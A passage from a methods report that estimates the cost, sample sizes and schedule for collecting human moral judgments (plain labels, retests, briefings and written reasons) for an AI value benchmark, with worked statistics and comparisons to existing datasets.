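| 0.5 | Single question, Broockman and colleagues | 182% |
| 0.66 | Ratings of dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 137% |
| 0.9 | Index of several questions, Broockman and colleagues | 46% |

Asking twice is therefore poor value for a single item, but it could halve the cost of measuring a person's average across many related items. It also becomes better value as the second answer gets more expensive. If half the returning respondents read a 300-word briefing for each item, the second answers cost an average of $0.28, and the two-session design roughly breaks even at a correlation of 0.66.

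If a benchmark only measures how opinion divides on each item, and first and second answers are priced equally, it is always better to pay new people than to pay for retests. At 70% retention, getting 25 people to answer twice takes about 36 first answers and 25 second ones. The same money would buy single answers from 61 people. If the two sessions correlate at 0.66, the repeated answers are partly redundant, and the whole set is only about as informative as single answers from 41 people.

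### Waiting for the second session

A retest adds the gap between the two sessions to the schedule, plus the time people take to respond. They can respond quickly. In the year-long Prolific study, most of those who returned did so within 24 hours of the follow-up's launch. If a large benchmark recruits in batches, early batches can take the retest while later ones are starting, so the team waits for the full gap only once.

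Replacing dropouts afterwards would mean waiting through the retest delay again, because the replacements also need two sessions. Recruiting extra people at the start is quicker, but there must be enough of them to allow for chance variation in how many return. With 36 first answers per item and 70% retention, the average item gets 25 pairs, but about 40% of items get fewer. Reducing that share to about 5% takes 42 first answers per item and raises the cost by nearly a fifth.

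Short gaps also leave less time for quality checks. According to Jones, people on Prolific can start the next session only after the researcher approves their previous submission, and automatic approval takes 21 days. With a one-week gap and 70% retention, a team retesting the whole reference case would have to review about 8,900 first sessions, each within a week of its completion.

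## How many answers each item needs

The reference case uses 25 labels per item. Whether that is enough depends on what a team wants to learn. Estimating how opinion divides on a single item, such as the case of Maria and Peter, takes many labels on that item. Ranking two models can take fewer labels per item, because every item in the benchmark adds evidence. Finding out whether reflection changes people's answers takes two sets of labels, each large enough to compare with the other.

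### The margin of error on one item

Suppose a share *p* of the population would answer "yes" to an item, and *K* randomly chosen people answer it. The share of "yes" answers varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of:

> √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *K*]

In about 95% of samples, the result is within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, a distance called the margin of error. The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly, where it equals 0.98 ÷ √*K* for *K* labels. With an even split, a margin of 20 points takes 24 labels and a margin of 10 points takes 96.

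| Labels per item | Margin at a 50–50 split | Margin at an 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points | ±35 points |
| 10 | ±31 points | ±25 points |
| 24 | ±20 points | ±16 points |
| 96 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 384 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

The figures for 5 and 10 labels are rough, because the formula is an approximation that works poorly in small samples.

If 15 of 25 respondents accept the decision to give Maria the kidney, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 79%, so the sample doesn't establish that most people accept it. If exactly 60% of the population would accept it, a majority of respondents would still reject it in 15% of samples of 25 people, compared with 32% of samples of five and 2% of samples of 95. These figures assume a random sample of the population. Volunteers on a survey platform aren't a random sample, and collecting more answers from the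 same platform doesn't correct for that.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. A team could start with ten answers per item and buy more wherever they differ. This approach would miss some divided items, because if 80% of people would say "yes" to an item, ten respondents will all say "yes" 11% of the time.

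Identifying the items that divide people most also takes more labels than matching the overall distribution of answers. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, using either all the labels or a random subset. Ten labels per item gave 91% of the improvement that 100 gave in matching the distribution of people's answers, but only 74% of the improvement in identifying the items people disagreed about. That second improvement leveled off at 20 to 50 labels. A smaller test on the safety of chatbot conversations showed a similar gap. Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment can't show whether spending the money on more items would have been better.

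### Comparing two models on a fixed budget

A team that can afford 10,000 labels could buy ten for each of 1,000 items or 100 for each of 100 items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of real human labels to simulate this choice for budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item. In each simulation, model A gave every answer with the same probability as people did, while model B's probabilities were 70% human and 30% random noise. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could show that A was better.

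The models were scored in four ways. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation and KL divergence measure how far a model's full distribution of answers is from the human one. "Wins" counts the items on which one model's distribution is closer to the human one than the other model's is. The table gives the smallest total number of labels that was sufficient, with the best number of labels per item in brackets.

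| Human labels | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
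| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

When two models were compared by accuracy, one or two labels per item were usually best. With many answers per item, even the noisier model's most common answer tends to be right, which makes the models harder to tell apart. In one example with a total of 2,500 labels, the less noisy model scored higher in 86% of simulations with one label on each of 2,500 items, but in only 56% with 25 labels on each of 100 items.

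Total variation worked best with at least 40 labels per item. A small example shows why a handful isn't enough. Suppose people divide evenly on the kidney item, and one model predicts 50% "yes" while another predicts 60%. With five human labels, each prediction misses the observed share by an average of 19 points, so the item gives no reason to prefer the better model. With 25 labels, the correct prediction misses by 8 points on average and the wrong one by 12. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), recommend more items for testing whether a model matches the majority, and more raters, often over ten per item, for capturing the range of opinion.

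The largest numbers of labels per item in the table would be poor choices for a real benchmark. At 140 labels per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only seven items. Seven are enough in the simulation because model B has the same kind of noise on every item, but a real model might judge medical cases well and family disputes badly. The simulated models also gave only as many answers per item as the people did, whereas a real team can cheaply ask a model the same question hundreds of times. Pandita and colleagues note that they couldn't afford to collect new human data to check their results.

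Telling similar models apart takes far more labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports comparable simulations for numerical ratings from seven datasets. Models were scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean rating. For toxicity ratings, separating two models took 500 labels at first, 2,000 after the maximum error in one model's ratings was halved, and 10,000 after it was halved again. At the middle setting, 100 labels per item worked best in six of the seven datasets, and one dataset of tweets about Brexit needed 100,000 labels in total. With 1,000 items, separating the models took at least 25 raters per item.

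The reference case has 125,000 labels, more than any of the totals that were sufficient in these simulations. A team that only wants to rank models could therefore buy far fewer, unless the models' scores are very close or the team also wants a ranking for each topic.

### Why other studies favour more items

Some research recommends spending the money on more items instead. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators' ratings to rank translation systems, and compared one rating per document with two ratings on half as many documents. For both German and Chinese, the single ratings gave rankings that were more likely to hold up when the researchers repeated the simulated study.

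Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, reached a similar conclusion using conversations in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each line. They used the labels on one line to predict those on the next. In all 15 comparisons, predictions were better when they spread the labels evenly across lines than when they used all three labels on some lines and none on others, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. In a separate test on single lines, a second label improved the prediction of another annotator's answer only about a third as much as the first. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours more items, for large budgets and certain comparisons with two possible outcomes.

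These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were estimating different things. Riley and colleagues wanted each system's average quality over many documents. If a benchmark has *N* items with *K* independent labels each, the variance of an average over all labels is:

> (variance between items ÷ *N*) + (variance within items ÷ *NK*)

A fixed budget fixes *NK* and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as the number of items grows, so one label per item is always best for estimating an average. But one label can't show how people divide on an item. Even in translation research, each item needs more ratings when individual items matter. Riley and colleagues cite Graham and co-authors, who concluded that scoring individual segments of text takes at least 15 ratings each.

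The emotion study has little bearing on whether a value benchmark should have 10 or 25 labels per item, because it only compared ways to spread labels with at most three per line. Wen and colleagues warn against treating their result as a universal rule. They also tried to predict which lines would benefit most from extra labels. Allocating labels by these predictions beat spreading them evenly in two datasets but not in the third, so a team should test any such method on its own items first.

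Most of this research counts only the cost of labels, but items cost money too. For an average over the whole benchmark, the cheapest number of labels per item is:

> √[(cost of an item ÷ cost of a label) × (variance within items ÷ variance between items)]

If the shares of "yes" answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the variance within items is twice the variance between them. If items then cost $5 each, as in *MoCa*, and plain labels cost $0.17, the best number of labels per item is about 8. If each item also needs a $50 briefing and each label costs $0.49, the best number rises to 15. An expensive briefing is therefore a reason to collect more labels per item, even when a team only wants an average.

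*AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, uses three labels per item. Models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, so a pass-or-fail verdict may need relatively few items. The additional items mainly made the score more precise.

### When one person answers many items

The 25 labels on the kidney item come from 25 different people, but each of them also answers other items. Someone who rarely condemns anyone will probably accept the decision to give Maria the kidney and most other decisions too. An average over the benchmark is therefore less precise with 20 labels from one person than with one label from each of 20 people.

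The design effect measures this loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for *m* items per person is:

> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between people. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

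| Items per person | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (plain labels) | 1.38 | 1.95 | 2.90 |
| 8 (own briefing for each item) | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 6 (written reasons) | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

At a correlation of 0.05, 125,000 plain labels are equivalent to about 64,000 independent ones, while the same number of labels with written reasons is equivalent to 100,000. A label with reasons therefore costs 3.5 times as much as a plain one ($0.60 against $0.17), but only about 2.3 times as much per independent label. This advantage disappears if the same few people complete many sessions. Someone who completes five sessions of 20 items has answered 100, which raises the design effect to almost 6.

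The correlations in the table are assumptions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that nobody has directly measured this correlation for people who rate chatbot answers to help train language models. A benchmark team could estimate it from a pilot in which each person answers several items.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues studied how this dependence affects comparisons between models. The toxicity dataset was divided into batches of 20 comments, and the same five people rated every comment in a batch. When the researchers ignored the batches, 500 labels were enough to tell two simulated models apart on seven of their eight metrics. When they kept each batch and its raters together, four of those seven metrics, including accuracy, needed 2,500 labels and the other three needed 1,000.

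The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only certain budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels. The true increase for those four metrics could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. In a dataset where all 123 raters judged all 350 chatbot conversations, keeping track of the raters mattered less. The smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error stayed at 1,000 labels, but the best number of labels per item rose from 40 to 100.

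Reshuffling the sets in matrix sampling keeps any group of items from depending on a single group of people. Each person's habits still affect every item they answer.

An influence that all respondents share is harder to overcome. Everyone who reads a briefing on the kidney item reads the same wording, including any slant. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of correlated labels that are worth *n* independent ones:

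> *n*(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − *n*ρ)

If the slant in a typical briefing moves the share of "yes" answers by 7 points, ρ is about 0.02 at an even split, and it takes 49 labels to match 25 independent ones. If the slant moves it by 10 points, ρ is 0.04 and no number of labels can match 25 independent ones. The team would do better to pay for a second, independently written briefing and give it to half the respondents.

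### Detecting a change after reflection

The simplest way to test whether reflection changes answers is to collect plain labels from one group and reflective labels from another. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. If opinion is close to evenly divided, each group needs about:

> 3.92 ÷ *d*² people

Detecting a 10-point shift on one item therefore takes about 390 people per group. For the kidney item, this would cost around $300 if one group gave plain labels and the other also wrote reasons. With the reference case's 25 labels in each group, the team could reliably detect only shifts of about 40 points or more.

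Asking the same people before and after reflection can take far fewer. If a share *s* of people change their answer in either direction, the number of completed pairs is about:

> 7.85 × *s* ÷ *d*²

| People who change their answer | Pairs needed to detect a 10-point shift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79 |
| 20% | 157 |
| 30% | 236 |
| 50% | 393 |

In the first row, everyone who changes their answer changes it in the same direction. In the last row, the two answers are essentially unrelated, so the design needs as many people as there are in one of the separate groups.

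The second row is more realistic for a divisive item, because the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues imply that about a fifth of people would change their answer even without a new briefing. Among 157 people, a 10-point shift would mean roughly 24 moving from "no" to "yes" and 8 moving the other way. With 70% retention, the team would need 224 first answers to get 157 pairs.

This design also assumes that answers wouldn't have shifted without the reflection. People might become more accepting because they have seen the case before, or because of something in the news between the sessions. A control group that answers twice without reflecting would rule this out. With that group added, a single item needs about 1,000 answers in all if 20% of people change theirs, compared with fewer than 800 if two separate groups each answer once. The team could instead ask for both answers in one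 session, with the briefing in between. Few people would drop out, but some would stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

### Pooling over items

A team can detect much smaller shifts by averaging over many items. The table assumes that each item has 25 plain labels and 25 labels from an informed survey, given by different people. The figures for more than one item also allow for design effects with a correlation of 0.05.

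| Items in the average | Smallest average shift the team could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points |
| 25 | 10 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points |

With 25 labels per group on each of 25 items, a team can detect a 10-point average shift, even though no single item would be enough. These figures apply to the average over the items tested. Drawing a conclusion about similar items takes more data, because reflection may matter more on some items than on others.

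*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the design effect to handle this problem in repeated tests of the same programming tasks. The same method works here if ρ is the share of variance in the differences that lies between items. If the true shift varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, ρ is about 0.04, and 100 items with 25 pairs of labels each give only as much precision as about 1,230 independent pairs. If we also allow for respondents' habits, the smallest detectable shift on 100 items rises from 5 points to nearly 7. Adding items reduces this uncertainty, but adding labels to the same items removes only part of it.

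Averages can also hide large changes. If briefings raise approval by 10 points on half the items and lower it by 10 points on the rest, the average shift is zero. To detect such changes, the team could predict the direction for each item before collecting the data, or measure the typical size of the differences regardless of direction. With 25 labels per group, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 14 points when approval is evenly split, and real 10-point shifts would raise this to about 17 points. Detecting that increase takes roughly 80 items. With five labels per group, it would take around 1,500 items and almost four times as many labels in total.

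## The total cost and duration of labelling thousands of items

In the reference case, respondents' time costs between $18,000 and $65,000, depending on the survey design. A plain label takes 31.8 seconds, so 125,000 of them take 1,103 hours and cost $17,647 at $16 an hour.

A retest more than doubles the number of answers needed. At 70% retention, the team has to collect 178,571 first answers (125,000 ÷ 0.7) to get 125,000 second ones, for a total of 303,571.

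| Design | Answers | Seconds each | Respondent-hours | Sessions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 125,000 | 31.8 | 1,103 | 6,250 | $17,600 |
| Retest pairs, 70% retention | 303,600 | 31.8 | 2,679 | 15,200 | $42,900 |
| Own 300-word briefing for each item | 125,000 | 95.3 | 3,309 | 15,600 | $52,900 |
| Written reasons | 125,000 | 116.5 | 4,044 | 20,800 | $64,700 |

The sessions contain 20 items for plain labels and retests, eight for briefings and six for written reasons.

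### Overhead, discarded answers and briefings

Overhead adds $0.52 to each session, except the second session of a retest, where it adds $0.24. The next table also assumes that 95% of answers pass the checks in each session, except for written reasons, where only 76% pass because of blank boxes and AI-written text. The last column adds the cost of preparing briefings, which is $250,000 if 5,000 of them cost $50 each.

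| Design | Respondents' time | With overhead | With discarded answers | With briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | $18,000 | $21,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Retest pairs | $43,000 | $49,000 | $53,000 | $53,000 |
| Own briefing, $50 each | $53,000 | $61,000 | $64,000 | $314,000 |
| Own briefing, model draft and ten-minute check | $53,000 | $61,000 | $64,000 | $106,000 |
| $50 briefing shared by ten items | $21,000 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $51,000 |
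| Written reasons | $65,000 | $75,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 |

A separate $50 briefing for every item makes the informed survey three times as expensive as the retest, even though briefings cost less than written reasons if we count only respondents' time. If a model drafts the briefings, the two designs cost about the same. If ten items can share each briefing, the informed survey costs slightly less than the retest.

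At the much higher price of $0.65 per label that *MoCa*'s budget implies, 125,000 plain labels would cost $81,000 instead of $22,000.

### Staff time

The budget so far leaves out the cost of the staff who run the study. *Survey Costs* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop, co-sponsored by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, where about 100 survey professionals compared how they track spending. It divides costs into three kinds. Variable costs, such as payments to respondents, rise with sample size. Fixed costs, such as the hours spent programming the questionnaire, belong to one study but don't depend directly on its sample size. Infrastructure costs, such as software licences, support many studies at once.

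Workshop participants often said that fixed costs can make up a large part of a survey's budget, but they had little data on how large. Most of the research they presented covered only the variable costs of collecting answers. Recorded staff hours can also be too low, because some organisations let salaried employees charge no more than 40 hours a week to projects, even if they work longer.

Online samples may need more staff time than a team would expect from their low prices. Olson and colleagues describe one comparison in which opt-in panels and open survey links cost about as much as other methods during data collection, on average, but their data took substantially more time to manage and process. A benchmark team would spend much of that time on duplicate accounts, suspicious answers and disputes over rejected work.

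If one person works on the benchmark for six months, or about 1,000 hours, at $50 an hour, that adds $50,000 to the cost of any design. Preparing the items at *MoCa*'s $5 each adds another $25,000. The total is then $97,000 with plain labels and $174,000 with written reasons. Written reasons cost 4.5 times as much as plain labels when only the labelling is counted, but 1.8 times as much for a team that also has to pay for staff and items.

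Briefings cost the same however many people answer each item, but every new item adds to their cost, so they are hard to classify as either a fixed or a variable cost. Survey companies also disagree about how to classify costs. When companies bidding for work on a large European survey of ageing had to label 11 budget components as fixed or variable, they all agreed on only one.

### Changing one assumption at a time

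Each row of the next table changes one assumption. The costs include overhead, discarded answers and $50 briefings, but not staff time or the items themselves.

| Change | Plain labels | Retest pairs | Own $50 briefing | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference case) | $22,000 | $53,000 | $314,000 | $99,000 |
| 10 labels per item | $9,000 | $21,000 | $276,000 | $40,000 |
| 96 labels per item | $84,000 | $204,000 | $497,000 | $380,000 |
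| 1,000 items | $4,000 | $11,000 | $63,000 | $20,000 |
| 20,000 items | $88,000 | $213,000 | $1,257,000 | $395,000 |
| Five countries, 25 labels per item in each | $110,000 | $266,000 | $571,000 | $494,000 |
| Probability panel at $20 a session | $132,000 | $329,000 | $579,000 | $546,000 |

For briefings, the number of items affects the cost most. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 items adds $943,000, while going from 25 to 96 labels per item adds $182,000. Cutting the labels per item to ten saves only 12%, because the team still has to write every briefing. For the other designs, the number of items and the number of labels per item affect the cost about equally.

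The panel row is the least certain because its $20 is an assumption, not a quoted price. A probability panel recruits people at random from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses, rather than letting them sign up. A session in the reference case costs about $3.30 to $3.60 on Prolific, so switching to a panel that charged more than about $14 per session would add more to the cost of plain labels or written reasons than labelling four times as many items would.

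Whether a better sample justifies that price depends on its purpose. *Maximize Power* compares three German online panels with low, medium and high prices, and finds that identical survey experiments gave similar enough results on each that it recommends the lowest cost per respondent. That advice suits a team testing whether a briefing changes people's answers, but it is less helpful for a benchmark meant to show how opinion divides across a whole country, because an experiment on an online panel can't include people who never join one. But paying more doesn't guarantee better data. Olson and colleagues mention a comparison of an opt-in web sample, a probability panel and a sample of postal addresses in which the most expensive option did not always do best.

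The cost of adding countries depends on how many labels each country needs. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected at least 24 labels per item for *D3CODE*, a dataset on offensive language, with at least three from each of eight world regions. If pay is equal, spreading 25 labels over several countries costs about the same as collecting them all in one. But three labels are too few to show how opinion divides within a region. A team that wants 25 labels per item from each of five countries would pay about five times as much as for one country.

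Translation may cost more than the labels. At an assumed ten cents a word, translating 5,000 scenarios of 100 words costs $50,000 per language, more than twice the $22,000 for a country's plain labels. Translating the 300-word briefings as well raises this to $200,000. Davani and colleagues avoided the expense by using English everywhere and recruiting only people who said they read and wrote it well. In many countries, such people are unlikely to be typical of the population. A translated survey can also take longer than planned. In one study at the AAPOR workshop, interviews overran, especially those in languages other than English.

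### How long it takes

Crowd workers can produce 125,000 short answers in a few days. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes a project that collected 127,080 labels for parts of sentences in research abstracts. Twenty workers labelled each part in each of two versions of the task. The researchers posted the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, in four batches between 22 August and 7 September 2023. Workers finished each batch within a day.

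Moral scenarios take longer to read, and a careful team would check early answers before ordering more. The next table is therefore based on 1,000 sessions a day, which would give 20,000 plain answers or 6,000 with written reasons. It includes the extra sessions needed to replace discarded answers. The last column shows how many active panel members the team would need if a quarter of them took part, each in one session (or one pair of sessions for a retest).

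| Design | Sessions | Days of collection | Active members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 6,600 | 7 | 26,000 |
| Retest pairs, two-week gap | 9,900 first, 6,600 second | 25 | 40,000 |
| Own briefing for each item | 16,400 | 17 | 66,000 |
| Written reasons | 27,300 | 28 | 109,000 |

Collecting the first sessions of the retest takes about ten days. The earliest respondents can return two weeks after they started, and the last respondents finish about ten days after that. If the gap between sessions were four weeks instead of two, collection would take around 39 days.

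Preparation can take much longer than collection. Writing 5,000 briefings at one hour each would take ten full-time writers about 12 weeks. If a model drafted the briefings and the same ten people spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take two weeks. Reading all 125,000 written reasons at ten seconds each would take one person almost nine weeks, but that reader could start while answers were still arriving.

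A schedule should also leave time for a pilot, ethics approval and contracts. Many participants in the AAPOR workshop said that contract negotiations between organisations often take months or even years. A university team that opens a Prolific account avoids most of this negotiation, but a team that hires a separate survey company in each country may not.

### When a panel runs out of people

Prolific's *Product Updates* puts the platform's worldwide pool at more than 245,000 people active in the past 90 days. If a quarter of them took part, the resulting 61,000 or so respondents would be enough for every design in the reference case, with each person completing one session or retest pair.

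Limiting the sample to one country leaves fewer people to recruit. The 101,954 active members in the United States cited earlier would be enough for plain labels, retests or answers with individual briefings, but slightly short of the 109,000 needed for written reasons. The 53,504 members in the United Kingdom would be enough for plain labels or retests, but not for individual briefings or written reasons. Where there are too few members, some would have to take part more than once.

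The 90-day count may also overstate how many people are available in a given week. Prolific has added a filter for recent activity because people who matched a study's criteria last time may be less active now. Recruiting only recently active users should make an invitation more likely to succeed, but it shrinks the pool.

The reference case becomes unrealistic for a minority sample. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the American pool, or about 5,100 people, and a quarter of them take part. Each participant would have to supply about 98 usable labels, for a total of 125,000. That would take each person about five sessions with plain labels, or about 21 with written reasons. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.05, the 125,000 labels would be statistically equivalent to only about 21,000 independent ones.

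If the team limited each person to one session, the same people could provide 25 usable plain labels per item for about 970 items, but 25 labels with written reasons per item for only about 230. So a minority sample needs a much smaller benchmark or fewer labels per item, whatever the budget. Waiting a few months would help only to the extent that new people joined the platform.

Studies can run out of respondents sooner in small countries. Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 100 respondents in each of 21 countries but missed the target in South Korea and Qatar. Respondents had to read English well, which made them harder to recruit than they would have been for a survey in the local language. Even with 100 respondents, each person would have to answer 1,250 items to supply 125,000 labels.

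### What comparable projects collected

Researchers have already collected plain judgments on the scale of the reference case. The closest match is *D3CODE*, for which 4,309 people rated 4,554 social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, which took a median of 13 minutes. Davani and colleagues say they paid above market rates but don't give a total cost.

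Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), at Stanford University and other institutions, built a larger dataset of online comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, in sessions of 20 comments. This required about 26,900 sessions, nearly as many as the reference case would need for written reasons. The 17,280 participants therefore completed more than one session each on average. They earned $1 per session for a median of 13 minutes' work, or about $4.60 an hour. Total pay would have been about $27,000 before fees.

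Safety ratings of chatbot conversations take more work per item. For the smaller of the two datasets in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. Each conversation took a median of two minutes, so a typical rater spent nearly 12 hours on the task. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work. The larger dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each. Together, the datasets contain about 115,000 ratings of whole conversations, close to the reference case's 125,000, but they cover only 1,340 items. The paper measures effort in ratings and minutes, not dollars.

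The table estimates what these projects would cost at $16 an hour, treating the median time as the average.

| Project | Ratings | People | Estimated cost | Cost per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D3CODE* | at least 109,000 | 4,309 | $15,000 | $0.14 or less |
| Stanford toxicity data | 538,000 | 17,280 | $93,000 | $0.17 |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 43,050 | 123 | $23,000 | $0.53 |

The first two are close to the reference price of a plain label, which is $0.17 with overhead. This makes the $22,000 estimate for plain labels more believable than it would be based on *MoCa*'s budget alone. But social media comments are often shorter than 100 words, so people may have spent longer on each word than Pew's rule allows.

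Video can make even a quick judgment more expensive. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of social norms, 90 people watched video clips and chose the best of several suggested answers. They earned $0.40 per clip and took a median of 76 seconds on each. At that rate, the 3,095 annotations would have cost about $1,240 in pay, and 125,000 would cost $50,000 before fees, close to the price of an informed survey without the writing.

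*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the largest collection of moral judgments, the Commonsense Norm Bank. Its 1.7 million judgments come mostly from existing crowdsourced datasets, and there is no single total cost for the collection. Buying that many plain labels at the reference case's price, including overhead and discarded answers, would cost about $300,000, or about $1.3 million with written reasons. Reusing existing judgments avoids this expense, but it doesn't make them reflective if people gave them without reflection.

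### Experts and citizens' assemblies

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, used 53 moral philosophy experts instead of crowd workers. They wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 scenarios. One criterion, for example, is whether the model recognises the risk to a sick climber. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario. The experts earned well above their local minimum wage, but the paper does not report their total pay.

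If each criterion took five minutes to write and 2.5 minutes to review, the work would take about 2,900 hours and cost $144,000 at $50 an hour. That is $144 per scenario, compared with about $20 for 25 labels with written reasons. The experts' criteria describe what good reasoning should consider, but two people per scenario are too few to show how the public divides on each scenario.

Citizens' assemblies are among the more expensive ways to collect reflective judgments. They bring together a broadly representative group of people, chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, published by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people. The cost depends on the size of the group, how long it deliberates, the balance of online and in-person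 meetings, and the amount of support and follow-up. If the smallest assembly costs the least and the largest costs the most, both cost £3,000 a person.

An assembly on organ transplants could vote on many cases like Maria and Peter's after the same discussions. If 100 members each judged the same 50 cases, a £300,000 assembly would produce 5,000 labels at £60 each, roughly a hundred times the price of a label with written reasons. Those labels would cover only 50 items, so covering all 5,000 would take 100 assemblies and cost £30 million. Members would have heard one another's arguments, so their votes would be less independent than answers from people who had never met.

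## Combining a small reflective sample with cheaper labels or model predictions

Giving each of the 5,000 items a $50 briefing would cost about $300,000. A team could instead brief respondents on only a few hundred items, and use plain labels on the whole benchmark to make the results from those items more precise. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. *Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling*, an article published by Statistics Canada, describes it as a traditional way to save money on surveys. *Chapter 11 Two-phase random sampling*, from an open textbook, gives the example of measuring carbon in soil, where cheap but rough sensor readings supplement accurate but expensive laboratory tests.

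### Correcting plain labels with reflective ones

Suppose an item's score is the share of its 25 respondents who answer "yes". The team first collects plain scores for all the items. It then picks some items at random, collects reflective scores for those from new respondents, and fits a line that predicts an item's reflective score from its plain one. If *b* is the slope of that line, the estimated average reflective score for the benchmark is:

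> average reflective score in the subset + *b* × (average plain score of all items − average plain score in the subset)

If the subset's average approval is 60% with plain labels and 54% with briefings, while the whole benchmark averages 62% with plain labels, the subset happens to contain slightly less acceptable decisions than the benchmark as a whole. With a slope of 0.8, correcting for this 2-point gap raises the estimate from 54% to 55.6%.

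The more closely the two kinds of score track each other, the more the plain labels help. If *N* items have plain scores, *n* of them also have reflective scores, the correlation between the two is ρ, and reflective scores have variance *S*² between items, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

> *S*² × [(1 − ρ²) ÷ *n* + ρ² ÷ *N*]

The first term comes from the part of the reflective scores that plain scores can't predict, so only more reflective labels reduce it. The second comes from having a limited number of items, which the formula treats as a sample of all the questions the team might have asked. If the team cares only about these items, the variance is smaller by *S*²/*N*, but the savings below stay the same.

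If a plain label costs λ times as much as a reflective one, the cheapest design gives reflective labels to this share of items:

> *n* ÷ *N* = √[λ(1 − ρ²)] ÷ ρ

If reflective labels become four times as expensive, the team should halve the share of items that receive them. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects using linked data* (2023) finds a similar square-root rule for studies that combine two datasets.

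### When two-phase sampling saves money

Plain labels cost money too, so the method can be more expensive than collecting only reflective labels on a smaller set of items. Murakami (1950), in *Some considerations on the ratio and regression estimates*, worked out when it pays. At equal precision, two-phase sampling is cheaper only if:

> ρ > 2√λ ÷ (1 + λ)

At a correlation of 0.8, combining the two kinds of label saves money only if reflective labels cost more than four times as much as plain ones. The table gives the break-even point for other correlations and the savings for three designs at their base prices. A label with a $50 briefing costs 17 times as much as a plain label, one with a model-drafted briefing 5.4 times, and one with written reasons 3.7 times.

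| Correlation | Reflective labels must cost more than | Saving, $50 briefings | Saving, model-drafted briefings | Saving, written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.9 times as much | 3% | none | none |
| 0.6 | 9.0 times | 11% | none | none |
| 0.7 | 6.0 times | 22% | none | none |
| 0.8 | 4.0 times | 37% | 11% | none |
| 0.9 | 2.5 times | 57% | 32% | 18% |

With $50 briefings and a correlation of 0.8, the best design puts reflective labels on 900 of the 5,000 items (18%). The plain labels cost $17,600 and the reflective ones $54,500, for a total of about $72,000. Without plain labels, the team would need reflective labels on 1,894 items for the same precision, which would cost $115,000. If reflective scores have a standard deviation of 30 points between items, either design gives the average a margin of error of about 1.4 points, before allowing for respondents who answer several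 items.

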